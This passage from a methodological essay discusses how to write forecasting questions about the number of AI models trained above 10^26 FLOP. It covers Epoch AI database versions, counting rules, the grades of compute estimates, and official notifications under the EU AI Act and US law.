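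A question about the number of models needs more rules than a question about the largest one. It could read:

> How many separate training runs for models first released in 2027 will have a central estimate of at least 10^26 FLOP in the copy of Epoch AI's Large-Scale AI Models file downloaded on 1 July 2028?

Asking about one release year keeps revisions to older models out of the answer. The other rules need more explanation:

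- **Version.** Definitions change between copies. One page by Epoch AI defines frontier models as the top five by compute at release, while Epoch AI's page from September 2025 uses the top ten. The person running the question should save the file on the stated day, because even a permanent web address can lead to a file that has changed.
- **Counting.** Models built on the same base model count once, under the release date of the base. It's also safer to count named models than rows. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database from March 2026, lists about 21,600 rows for all models, but Epoch AI describes a database of just over 3,500. Line breaks inside the notes may explain the difference.
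- **Uncertain estimates.** On the June 2025 list, counting only high-precision estimates gives 9 models above 10^25 FLOP. Adding the low-precision ones gives 23, and adding the speculative ones gives 33. With the 22 models that Epoch AI can't rule out, the total is 55. The question above uses central estimates of any grade, and a companion question could include models without a number. Epoch AI used to keep a category of "unconfirmed" large models for such cases, and DataHub's copy has separate fields for models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and models that may be. It has no such fields for 10^26, so the companion question would need its own test.
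- **Waiting period.** Because models and estimates can enter the database late, six months after the end of the year seems a reasonable minimum. Scoring the question again a year later would show how much the late estimates changed.

### Legal notifications

Official records would avoid some of these problems, because a provider can know its own compute when outsiders can't. The AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission, and requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). The Commission does not appear to have published such a list yet.

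The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so any list it publishes may leave out compute figures. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets providers argue against the classification when they notify, so a model above the threshold could be missing from the list. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. The number of notifications per year would be more useful than the names for scoring forecasts, and publishing it would reveal very little about any one company.

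The US state laws don't seem to have produced a public count either. Forecasters who plan to rely on official figures should have a fallback. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), the community gave a 90% chance that the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed and four weeks before xAI released Grok-3.
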